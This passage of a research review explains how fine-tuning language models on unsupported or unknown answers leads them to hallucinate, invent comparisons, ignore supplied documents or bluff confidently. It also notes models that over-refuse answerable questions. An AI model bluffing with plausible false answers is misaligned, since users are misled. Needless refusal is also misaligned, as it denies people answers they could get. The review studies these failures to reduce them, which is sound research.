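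Sharma and colleagues describe MAIRA-X, the successor to MAIRA-2, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on 2.4 million examinations, with earlier images and reports where available. The researchers had to build an elaborate cleaning process, partly because links between records were incomplete even in this large, well-linked archive. Nine radiologists then reviewed reports without knowing whether a model or a colleague had written them. They found critical errors in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports and 3.0% of the originals, and accepted 79.3% of MAIRA-X's reports and 84.6% of the originals without changes. The study does not count invented comparisons separately, and all its data came from one institution.

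Other recent systems still invent comparisons. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (November 2026), clinicians found unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in 8 of 22 cases (36.4%), though the sample was small and the review was not a formal blinded study. Ramesh and colleagues had described the fault and traced it to the training reports four years before this paper.

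## Answers written from documents placed in the prompt

Most writers keep no record of the information they use, unlike a hospital, which can find an earlier scan in its archive long after the radiologist has written the report. Someone who answers a history question may draw on a book they read ten years ago, and nobody can add that to the prompt afterwards. One way around this is to have demonstrators look everything up as they work and record what they read.

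In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using passages found with a text-only web browser. Contractors first demonstrated the task by searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages, and the models learned to issue the same commands. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step, the prompt described the current page and summarised the model's earlier actions. When the model quoted a passage, the software saved the text with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from a prompt that contained only the question and the saved quotes.

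The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. Unlike the expert in the two-box game, these demonstrators showed how to find something out. They probably had to look up a lot, since the questions covered science, history and current events. Schulman, who helped lead the project, said on the podcast Talk RL that the people judging the answers didn't necessarily know anything about the topics.

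### What the recording leaves out

The browser gave demonstrators and the model nearly the same information, but demonstrators had read whole pages and could remember parts they had not quoted, whereas the model had only the quotes when writing an answer. Demonstrators also had their general knowledge. Contractors comparing answers counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and most of these contractors had a university degree.

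Demonstrators' judgment of sources is harder to record, because a demonstration shows which link someone clicked but not why they trusted that site over another. Nakano and colleagues wrote instructions on trustworthiness but found that the model did not pick up much of the nuance in them. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, the model replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

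The best model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, picked the best one. People preferred the picked answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the picked answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. These results were strong for 2021, but they don't measure what the demonstrations achieved by themselves, since people preferred the picked answers 68% of the time to those of a model trained on demonstrations alone.

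The remaining false statements were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining sources, not wild inventions. Nakano and colleagues did not measure hallucination directly, because contractors found subtle cases hard to spot.

### Passages that support half an answer

A cheaper method is to let annotators write an answer and attach their sources. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) checked how well this worked for ClimateGPT, which answers climate questions from retrieved passages. They used GPT-4o to split the training answers into single claims and judge whether the text in the prompt supported each one.

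| Writers and task | Examples | Claims supported by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Senior experts, source attached | 74 | 93% |
| Experts, source attached | 403 | 52% |
| Non-experts, source attached to an open question | 2,368 | 43% |
| Non-experts, task about a supplied text | 1,160 | 90% |

The experts had attached passages only for their crucial claims. The non-experts had given web addresses, and software then estimated which part of each page was most relevant. In both cases, the prompt looked complete, but about half the answer came from outside it.

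The finished 7-billion-parameter model had learned to do the same. Only 30% of its claims were supported by the passages it received. Thulke and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning without the non-experts' examples with attached sources, about 3,300 of some 78,000 examples, and the supported share rose to 57%. On a second set of questions, about climate policy documents, it rose from 44% to 58%.

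So the model made better use of retrieved passages after the researchers deleted most of the examples that contained them. Presumably it had learned from those examples that the passages were optional. When the researchers also dropped the well-supported tasks about a supplied text, the figure fell back to 49%, which suggests that demonstrations help when they stick to their source. All these percentages come from an automatic judge that the researchers only spot-checked.

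Deleting examples is the bluntest way to remove unsupported claims. Thulke and colleagues suggest supplying the missing context instead, by searching for a passage to support each claim and having a language model write one when the search fails. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) had already tested a similar method. When a training answer conflicted with what the model knew, GPT-3.5 wrote out the knowledge needed to answer, and the researchers put it in the prompt. This reduced the damage that such examples otherwise did. The experiment tested the original proposal fairly directly, with a model in place of the annotator, but GPT-3.5 could supply only public knowledge.

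### Whether the model reads what it is given

A model may answer from memory even when the prompt contains everything it needs. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured this with passages that contradict what a model learned in pretraining, such as an invented history in which the capital of France is Lyon. A model that answers "Paris" instead of "Lyon" is relying on its weights rather than the passage.

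In one study of three open models fine-tuned on three common instruction datasets, reliance on the passage in the prompt first rose and then fell. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. On questions about invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining.

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the model's declining reliance on the passage. To check whether it had memorised more facts about capitals during fine-tuning, they removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of the data, but reliance still fell. They also considered that too few examples might include a passage, but reliance fell when they kept only those that did. It fell even when they trained on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

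Their own explanation depends on whether the model needs the passage to answer. If a passage states that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model can't name Emmy's instrument without reading it. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in training, the Emmy examples have the higher loss and so influence the weights most, which teaches the model to use the passage. Once it does this well, the loss on those examples is small, and most of the remaining improvement comes from the Einstein examples, which the model can also answer from memory.

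They analyse this in a much simplified model with a single layer. Its input is a context $c$ (Bangkok), a subject $s$ (Thailand) and a relation $r$ (capital), and the score for an answer $a$ is

$$f_a=\sigma_c\,v_a(c)+\sigma_s\,v_a(s)+\sigma_r\,v_a(r)$$

where $v_a$ measures how strongly each part of the input points to that answer. The attention weights $\sigma$ add up to 1, so attention that goes to the subject has to come from somewhere else. If the examples that need their context are at least as numerous as the redundant ones, then under certain assumptions the first training step shifts attention towards the context and the second shifts it back towards the subject.

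Researchers tested the explanation on real models by removing the quarter of the training examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage. After training on the remaining examples, the models' reliance on the context barely fell with the instruction dataset Alpaca and did not fall at all with SQuAD. This is good evidence for the explanation, though benchmark scores were lower after training on the smaller Alpaca set.

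According to Goyal and colleagues, redundant facts in the prompt do some harm, because the model learns from them that it can answer without using the passage. This is a problem for the proposal to write everything into the prompt, which assumed that such facts would be harmless. But developers can find these examples without the annotators' help by computing the loss on each answer with the context left out.

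Adding training examples with false passages was less successful. Llama 2 followed false biographies more often, but it was no more likely to follow instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. When such examples equalled 10% of the Alpaca data, accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76% to 62%.

However, a model is not obviously at fault for rejecting a document that says Lyon is the capital of France. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) also found, in three model families, that instruction-tuned models followed a false context less than their base models did, but only when the false statement was short and came without supporting evidence. An order record contradicts nothing in the model's weights, so the decline may matter less for private information, though neither study tested that.

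The mix of training data may matter more when a model answers from documents in the prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on text supplied by the user. Marking those examples during training improved the models' use of context.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

Search systems often return text that is on the right topic but does not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. One can apply this test without knowing the correct answer. For example, a text stating only that Bob lives in Paris is insufficient for the question of which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a weekend train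 from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the definition with a question about the "Page Not Found" error: which famous laboratory kept the database of error messages in room 404? A passage on the usual causes of the error is highly relevant but insufficient to answer the question, because it doesn't mention CERN.

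The researchers labelled 115 deliberately difficult cases by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched their labels 93% of the time, so they used it to label three larger sets of questions. In one set, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

They then tested how models responded, with instructions to answer only from the documents. The models declined less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without and 18.6% with. Some of this drop was appropriate, since the documents often held the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Gemma 2 27B answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions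 for which the search had failed. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

These models are from 2024, and the exact rates are out of date. We would expect this pattern from a system that treats the presence of documents as a sign that it can answer. A training set where every question comes with documents and an answer would teach a model to do this.

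Refusing whenever the documents fall short would be too strict, because the larger models were still right 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Some of those questions had only two possible answers. For others, the documents contained part of the answer and the model could recall the rest. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about an actress's role in a sitcom, where the text included her name but not the role. The correct response to an incomplete prompt therefore depends on what the model can recall, which the experiments on rewriting volunteers' answers are meant to measure.

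### If every training prompt is complete

Suppose annotators manage to include everything the answer depends on in every training prompt. The model is then trained only on complete prompts, so the demonstrations don't show what it should write when information is missing. Yet once the model is in use, prompts usually lack something. For example, a customer who types "Where is my order?" does not paste in the shop's record of the parcel, and the shop's software may fail to find it.

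The model's behaviour in that case depends on how it generalises. The radiology results were mildly encouraging, since training with earlier scans reduced invented comparisons even when the scans were missing. Other experiments have been less encouraging.

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five sizes of the model Qwen3 on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training prompt included eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the test documents supported a wrong answer or there were none. The researchers call this "context addiction" and found it at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

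They attribute this to a model not needing to store what it can read. They prove that a longer context never increases the minimum information about a task that the weights must hold to reach a given error rate, and may reduce it. The proof does not show that training reaches this minimum, but a further experiment supports the explanation. A language model has feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts, and attention layers, which bring in information from the context. When Uzunoglu and colleagues updated only the feed-forward layers, the models performed better without documents. Updating only the attention layers helped the models use supporting documents but also made them easier to mislead with false ones.

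Differences in training data probably explain why Goyal and colleagues' models, by contrast, came to rely too little on the context. Many of their training passages repeated things the models already knew, so the models could answer more easily from memory. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment, answering from the context was presumably easier. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs directly.

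For the shop, a model that cannot answer without the record would be fine, provided it says so. Uzunoglu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which give a model no way to say that it cannot answer. Training a model to rely on supplied text can also make it worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned the chatbot Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers do not fully explain the drop, because scores also fell among answers of similar length.

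### Adding prompts with something missing

The natural fix is to include some incomplete prompts, each paired with a suitable reply. The shop could copy a complete example, delete the order record, and replace the reply promising Friday with one asking for the order number. Software could produce thousands of these, but it could delete only context that somebody had written down. If a promise relied on an unrecorded habit of the depot, it would stay in the data without a matching incomplete example.

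Joren and colleagues tried a version of this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 questions with documents from HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining several facts. In one run they kept all the correct answers. In two others they changed 400 answers to "I don't know", picking them at random in one run and from the questions with insufficient documents in the other.

| Fine-tuning | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
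|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| All correct answers | 39.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% |
| 400 refusals, at random | 39.2% | 28.6% | 32.2% |
| 400 refusals, where documents were insufficient | 38.0% | 30.4% | 31.6% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers made wrong answers more common, and including refusals in the training data did little to reverse this. After the same training, a Mistral model abstained on at most 2% of questions, down from 9.2%. Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) called the approach "not a good solution" in slides about the study.

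That verdict may be too harsh, because the training data still contained a lot of hidden context. Only 44% of the examples in the HotpotQA set the researchers drew on had sufficient documents, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 questions would have had insufficient ones. Changing 400 of those to refusals leaves about 720 that still trained the model to give an answer its documents did not support. The researchers also kept whichever version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favours guessing.

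Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, labelled every incomplete prompt. They paired questions with slightly wrong passages. For example, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a text about the theory of 1905. They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B to judge whether each passage was sufficient, and tested whether it would answer the answerable questions and reject the others.

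| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Trained to spot insufficient passages | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| Then trained on HotpotQA answers | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Trained with the two-stage method | 79.7% | 93.0% |

The more cautious model in the second row rejected far more of the questions it could not answer, but its accuracy on those it could answer fell by 27 percentage points, which Li and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity. Whether it is better than the original depends on how often prompts lack the needed context. If correct answers and proper rejections count equally, it is better only when more than about 51% of prompts lack that context. If a false answer does three times as much harm as a needless refusal, and all the lost correct answers became refusals, the threshold drops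 to about 26%.

The third row comes close to demonstrating the missing-context problem directly. After further training on questions that all had answers, the model rejected only 20.9% of unanswerable questions, well below its starting rate. A developer who teaches a model to refuse and later fine-tunes it on answered questions could lose the refusals without noticing.

The two-stage method avoided both losses. After training the model on insufficient passages, Li and colleagues trained it on 300 HotpotQA questions with extra instructions, such as a word limit, and examples of GPT-4 checking that it had obeyed every instruction. They added this second stage because they thought the model had stopped attending to parts of its prompt. The result is impressive for a small model, and better than GPT-4 Turbo's on the same test, but the training and test questions came from the same source and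 had the same kind of mismatch. The result also depended on the prompt's format. When the prompt asked for an answer followed by a label, "sufficient" or "insufficient", the two-stage model labelled only 66.0% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 84.0% after the first stage alone.

Joren and colleagues got better results without changing the answering model. They trained a very small second model to predict errors from the answering model's stated confidence and an automatic check of whether the documents were sufficient. The system withholds an answer when the predicted risk is too high. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%. A developer can set a strict threshold for a clinic and a looser one for a quiz, which is hard to do when the answering model itself has been trained to withhold answers.

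In the shop's case, asking for the order number is better than refusing, because the customer can usually supply it. Joren and colleagues describe asking for more information as part of ideal behaviour, but neither they nor Li and colleagues trained a model to do it. Demonstrations of asking would need at least two turns, so that they also cover what to do when the customer replies with the wrong number.

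## Training on facts the model does not know

The writers in the last three sections had a source in front of them, such as a passage or an earlier scan. Schulman's example about the film *Solo* is simpler because the prompt is just a question, the answer is a few words, and all that matters is whether the model already knows the fact. Researchers can therefore test the explanation on thousands of facts, if they can first find out which ones the model knows.

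### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this called SliCK. They took short questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on the public database Wikidata. Each question asks for one fact about one entity, such as where a person was born.

Whether a base model answers such a question correctly may depend on the example questions that come before it. The researchers therefore put each question to Google's base model PaLM 2-S after ten different sets of four examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 per question.

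| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer is right after all ten sets | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer is right after some sets | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only a random draw is ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
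| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" label was reliable. Even after fine-tuning on other questions, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. The "weakly known" label is less certain, since a model that guesses common occupations will sometimes correctly answer "journalist" for Scott McGrew without knowing anything about him.

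Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which no model could have learned, but worried that these would behave differently from real ones. Most new facts concern a name that already appears in the model's training data, so facts about invented people would cover only a small part of the problem. An invented fact about a real person would often contradict something the model had already learned, so it would test replacing knowledge rather than adding it.

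### Memorising does the damage

They then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, going through each set 50 times. The test used other questions, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data (epochs), when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. A model trained without the unknown examples scored about the same at that point, but the unknown examples lowered accuracy later, as the model memorised them. One model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point and 55.8% after all 50 epochs.

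Goldberg had expected the opposite, that merely memorising an odd example would do a model little harm. Stopping training early avoids most of this damage, although when the training data covers many tasks, the best stopping point may differ between them.

A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4.2 points as the model goes from learning none of the unknown examples to all of them. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

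The model also got worse at kinds of questions that were absent from the training set. After learning unknown facts about where places are, for instance, it made more mistakes about who had founded something. This effect was less than half as strong, with a coefficient of 3.0 in the formula instead of 8.3. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to produce answers without a basis, much as Schulman had suggested.

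They also tried replacing the training answers the model did not know with "I don't know". The table shows the results for the training set in which half of the answers were unknown to the model, as shares of all test questions.

| Answers to unknown training questions | When training stopped | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | At the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
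| "I don't know" | At the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers | After 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, the change led to about 7 fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. It also protected the model from the harm of long training, because no unknown facts were left to memorise. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses a gentler version that weights each training example according to how well the model knows the fact. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with ordinary SFT, and it more reliably said when it did not know the answer.

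### The 2026 replication

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three others. Most of their results come from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts kept out of training.

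Within two epochs the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so learning the question format did not cause the drop. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

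| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Only the feed-forward layers updated | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Only the attention layers updated | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalty for drifting from an earlier copy | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Unknown facts left out | – | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers prevented nearly all the damage by preventing the model from learning the new facts at all. It still learned the format. (One appendix says that updating all the attention weights is not enough to protect the known facts, which contradicts the paper's own tables.)

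The drift penalty lets the model learn the facts. The researchers trained the model for one epoch on known facts alone, froze a copy, and then trained on everything with the loss

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_\theta\right)$$

where the second term grows as the model's probabilities for the next token move away from the copy's. Kaplan and colleagues call this self-distillation, though the copy sees nothing that the model does not. Keeping the weights themselves close to their old values worked much less well. The best of several such methods left accuracy on the held-out facts at 83.4%.

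Fine-tuning can make a model lose some of what it knows even when the training set contains no unknown facts. When the training set contained only highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from roughly 16% to 4 or 5%. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on facts in the "maybe known" category. Of 34,426 facts that had been highly known, 3,192 (9%) dropped to weakly known or unknown. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was 1%. Some of these changes are noise, because sorting facts into categories relies on random draws, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part to the training.

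### Ordinary instruction data

Few developers fine-tune a model on thousands of bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of model-written answers that Schulman had criticised. They tested it on 229 factual questions whose answers it had known well before this training. They also gave it 200 requests and had another model compare its answers with reference answers to measure how well it followed instructions.

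| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred to the reference | Known facts answered correctly at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Drift penalty | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Only the attention layers updated | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The methods rank in the same order as in the first experiment, but the damage is much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues report that ordinary SFT lost 7.4 points, measured from the highest score any model reached during training. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, it lost only 2.6 points, or six questions out of 229, which could easily be chance. The other two methods finished 13 and 15 questions ahead of ordinary SFT, which is better evidence that they help. Judging by this experiment, a few epochs of ordinary instruction data make a model forget fairly little.

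### Towns that do not exist

Kaplan and colleagues then tested three explanations for the forgetting. The model might run out of capacity to store facts. It might learn to answer whether or not it has a basis for its answer, as Schulman proposed. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the network stores in a similar way.

The experiments used up to a million invented places, each assigned a real country. Half the experiments used names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

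When the model trained on a million places with name-like labels, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak, but when the labels were identifiers, it fell by only 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Limited memory cannot easily explain the difference, because a million identifiers should take up about as much memory as a million names.

The harm also varied in degree. The researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers, then measured how similar the original model's internal representations of these names were to its representations of real cities.

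| Kind of name (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Full name-like string | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory shows why similarity might matter. Suppose the network represents each place as a vector $k$ and each country as a vector $u$, and stores every fact in one shared matrix that turns places into countries. Learning that a new place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the matrix. For an old place $h$, the score of any country $y$ then changes by

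$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The last factor measures how similar the two places are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. An identifier has a vector that points elsewhere, so it hardly moves Milan. If enough such pushes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" and the model has forgotten where Milan is.

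Kaplan and colleagues conclude that such interference is a main cause of the hallucinations, and that their results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, had already found a similar effect in small models trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. When they fine-tuned these models on new people, knowledge of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly helped. A tiny network with no attention layers behaved similarly, which suggests that training disturbs the stored associations.

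### Similar names are not the whole story

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also used invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They continued the model's pretraining on reworded biographies of 2,000 of these people and left another 1,000 unknown to it. They then fine-tuned some copies of the model only on questions about known people. For other copies, they replaced all the questions on one topic, such as universities, with questions about unknown people.

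The replacement cut accuracy on that topic by more than half, even though the test covered only people the model had read about. Accuracy on real facts from Wikidata also fell.

Training did more harm when every fact on a topic was new than when the same number of new facts were mixed with known ones. Dang and colleagues built all the names from an English first name and a Chinese surname, so the new names were about as similar to the old ones in both cases, and similarity between names cannot by itself explain the difference. If every training question about universities is about someone the model does not know, the name does not help the model answer, and the model may learn to rely less on names whenever a question mentions universities.

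Their measurements fit this reading. The more new facts a topic contained, the less the model attended to the person's name when it produced an answer. A penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its earlier state reduced the errors. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable in their small models while the stored facts were corrupted. The two findings conflict about where the damage lies, though each may be correct for the models studied.

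The spread of errors depended more on wording than on meaning. After the model had trained on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning and different wording. This may be why learning where one thing is located affected answers about who founded another, since both kinds of questions are short and have a similar structure.

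Much of the lost knowledge was still in the model. Dang and colleagues trained a copy on unknown facts first, then on known facts, which made up the final fifth of the data. It scored nearly as well on the invented people as a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in random order worked less well. Accuracy recovered even on topics that the final fifth did not cover, so the model was not simply relearning those facts. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites other work in which forgetting after fine-tuning was often a change in how a model responds, with its abilities still intact.

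### Forgetting and bluffing

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's example was a film title that the model had never known. Forgetting that Milan is in Italy and making up the title of an unknown film both produce false statements, but a test for one of these errors may miss the other.

The habit of answering without a basis has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a model trained on enough baseless answers stops using its memory and gets familiar facts wrong. The experiment with identifiers is good evidence against this, because a million baseless answers barely changed the model's knowledge of real places. In the weak form, the model still recalls what it can, but when recall fails, it gives a plausible answer instead of "I don't know". This would not lower its score on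 familiar facts.

The shop's order numbers look much like random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that a model fine-tuned on thousands of replies about order numbers would retain its knowledge of geography. It could also name a delivery day for any order number a user typed in, including one that does not exist.

Updating only the attention layers was the paper's best protection against forgetting. The model trained this way kept nearly all its old knowledge but learned only 1% of the 8,000 unknown facts, so it got about 7,900 of its own training questions wrong. Since no training example contained an admission of ignorance, it presumably answered nearly all of those questions with some plausible place or language.

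The results with identifiers do not fully rule out even the strong form. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it might learn to ignore its memory only for strings of that kind. The half-disguised names would then do intermediate harm, as they did, because the model would treat them partly as places. Counting which countries the model wrongly names would help to settle this. If interference is the cause, the model should move Milan to the country of some similar-sounding new place, whereas a habit of guessing should produce common countries, whatever the new places were called.

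### What a model does when it has no idea

Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the weak form two years earlier, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They reasoned that a model cannot easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do with a single response to all of them is

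$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}L(P,y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the training answer to unfamiliar question $i$. For SFT, this works out as the overall mixture of answers to the unfamiliar training questions. It is the average from the two-box game again, for a player to whom the prompt gives no clue. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this mixture whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

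In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. For the first copy, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

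The model must have learned how to respond when it lacks the answer, because nothing about an unfamiliar test question makes B or C more likely, and forgetting does not explain this result.

One experiment compared three sets of training answers to trivia questions. The first gave the true answer to every question. The second gave "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and the third gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions. On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained on true answers was increasingly wrong, while the model trained to admit ignorance on unfamiliar questions increasingly said "I don't know". The model trained on random refusals said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Admissions of ignorance taught the model when to abstain only if they matched what it did not know. Human annotators cannot ensure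 that match by writing honestly, as Zhang and colleagues had pointed out.

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, Schulman's preferred remedy. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining lost none.

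The experiment shows that the training answers control how the model responds to unfamiliar questions. It does not show that the model bluffed less before fine-tuning, or that a model trained only on familiar questions would bluff less afterwards. Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest that some bluffing arises without human demonstrations. During ordinary pretraining, their models began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never read about as soon as they learned facts about individuals. The models were still less confident about these people than about those they had read about, and fine-tuning could build on that difference.

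Interference and bluffing may be the same process. If a model represents all unfamiliar questions somewhat alike, training it to answer one with a confident guess will push it towards guessing on the others, by the same formula that describes Milan's shift to Greece. Kaplan and colleagues note that the explanations are not mutually exclusive.

### Measuring bluffing directly

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started with two chatbots that admit ignorance when they should. They fine-tuned each on new facts, separately for invented people and organisations and for news from 2025, and then asked questions that no model could answer. After ordinary full fine-tuning, neither chatbot admitted ignorance in any of the tests.

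In one example, Llama 3 8B originally replied that it had no information about the death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, which was Pope Francis's. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

This is the behaviour that Schulman described, and the effect was nearly as large as possible. But the main results include no model fine-tuned on facts it already knew, so any training set in which every question gets a short, direct answer might have wiped out the admissions. Shen and colleagues' method froze most of the weights and penalized changes to the model's responses when a made-up name was swapped into the training questions. It raised appropriate admissions to between 95% and 100%, while the model still learned the new facts.

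Models may still carry internal signals that they lack an answer after fine-tuning stops them from saying so. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B admitted ignorance much less often after fine-tuning on HotpotQA questions, but that just 60 training steps on suitable refusals restored much of this behaviour. A simple classifier could also still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the fine-tuned model's internal activity, even when the classifier had been trained on the model's activity before fine-tuning. However, the unanswerable questions rested on false premises, and recognising a false premise is not quite the same as recognising that one lacks a fact.

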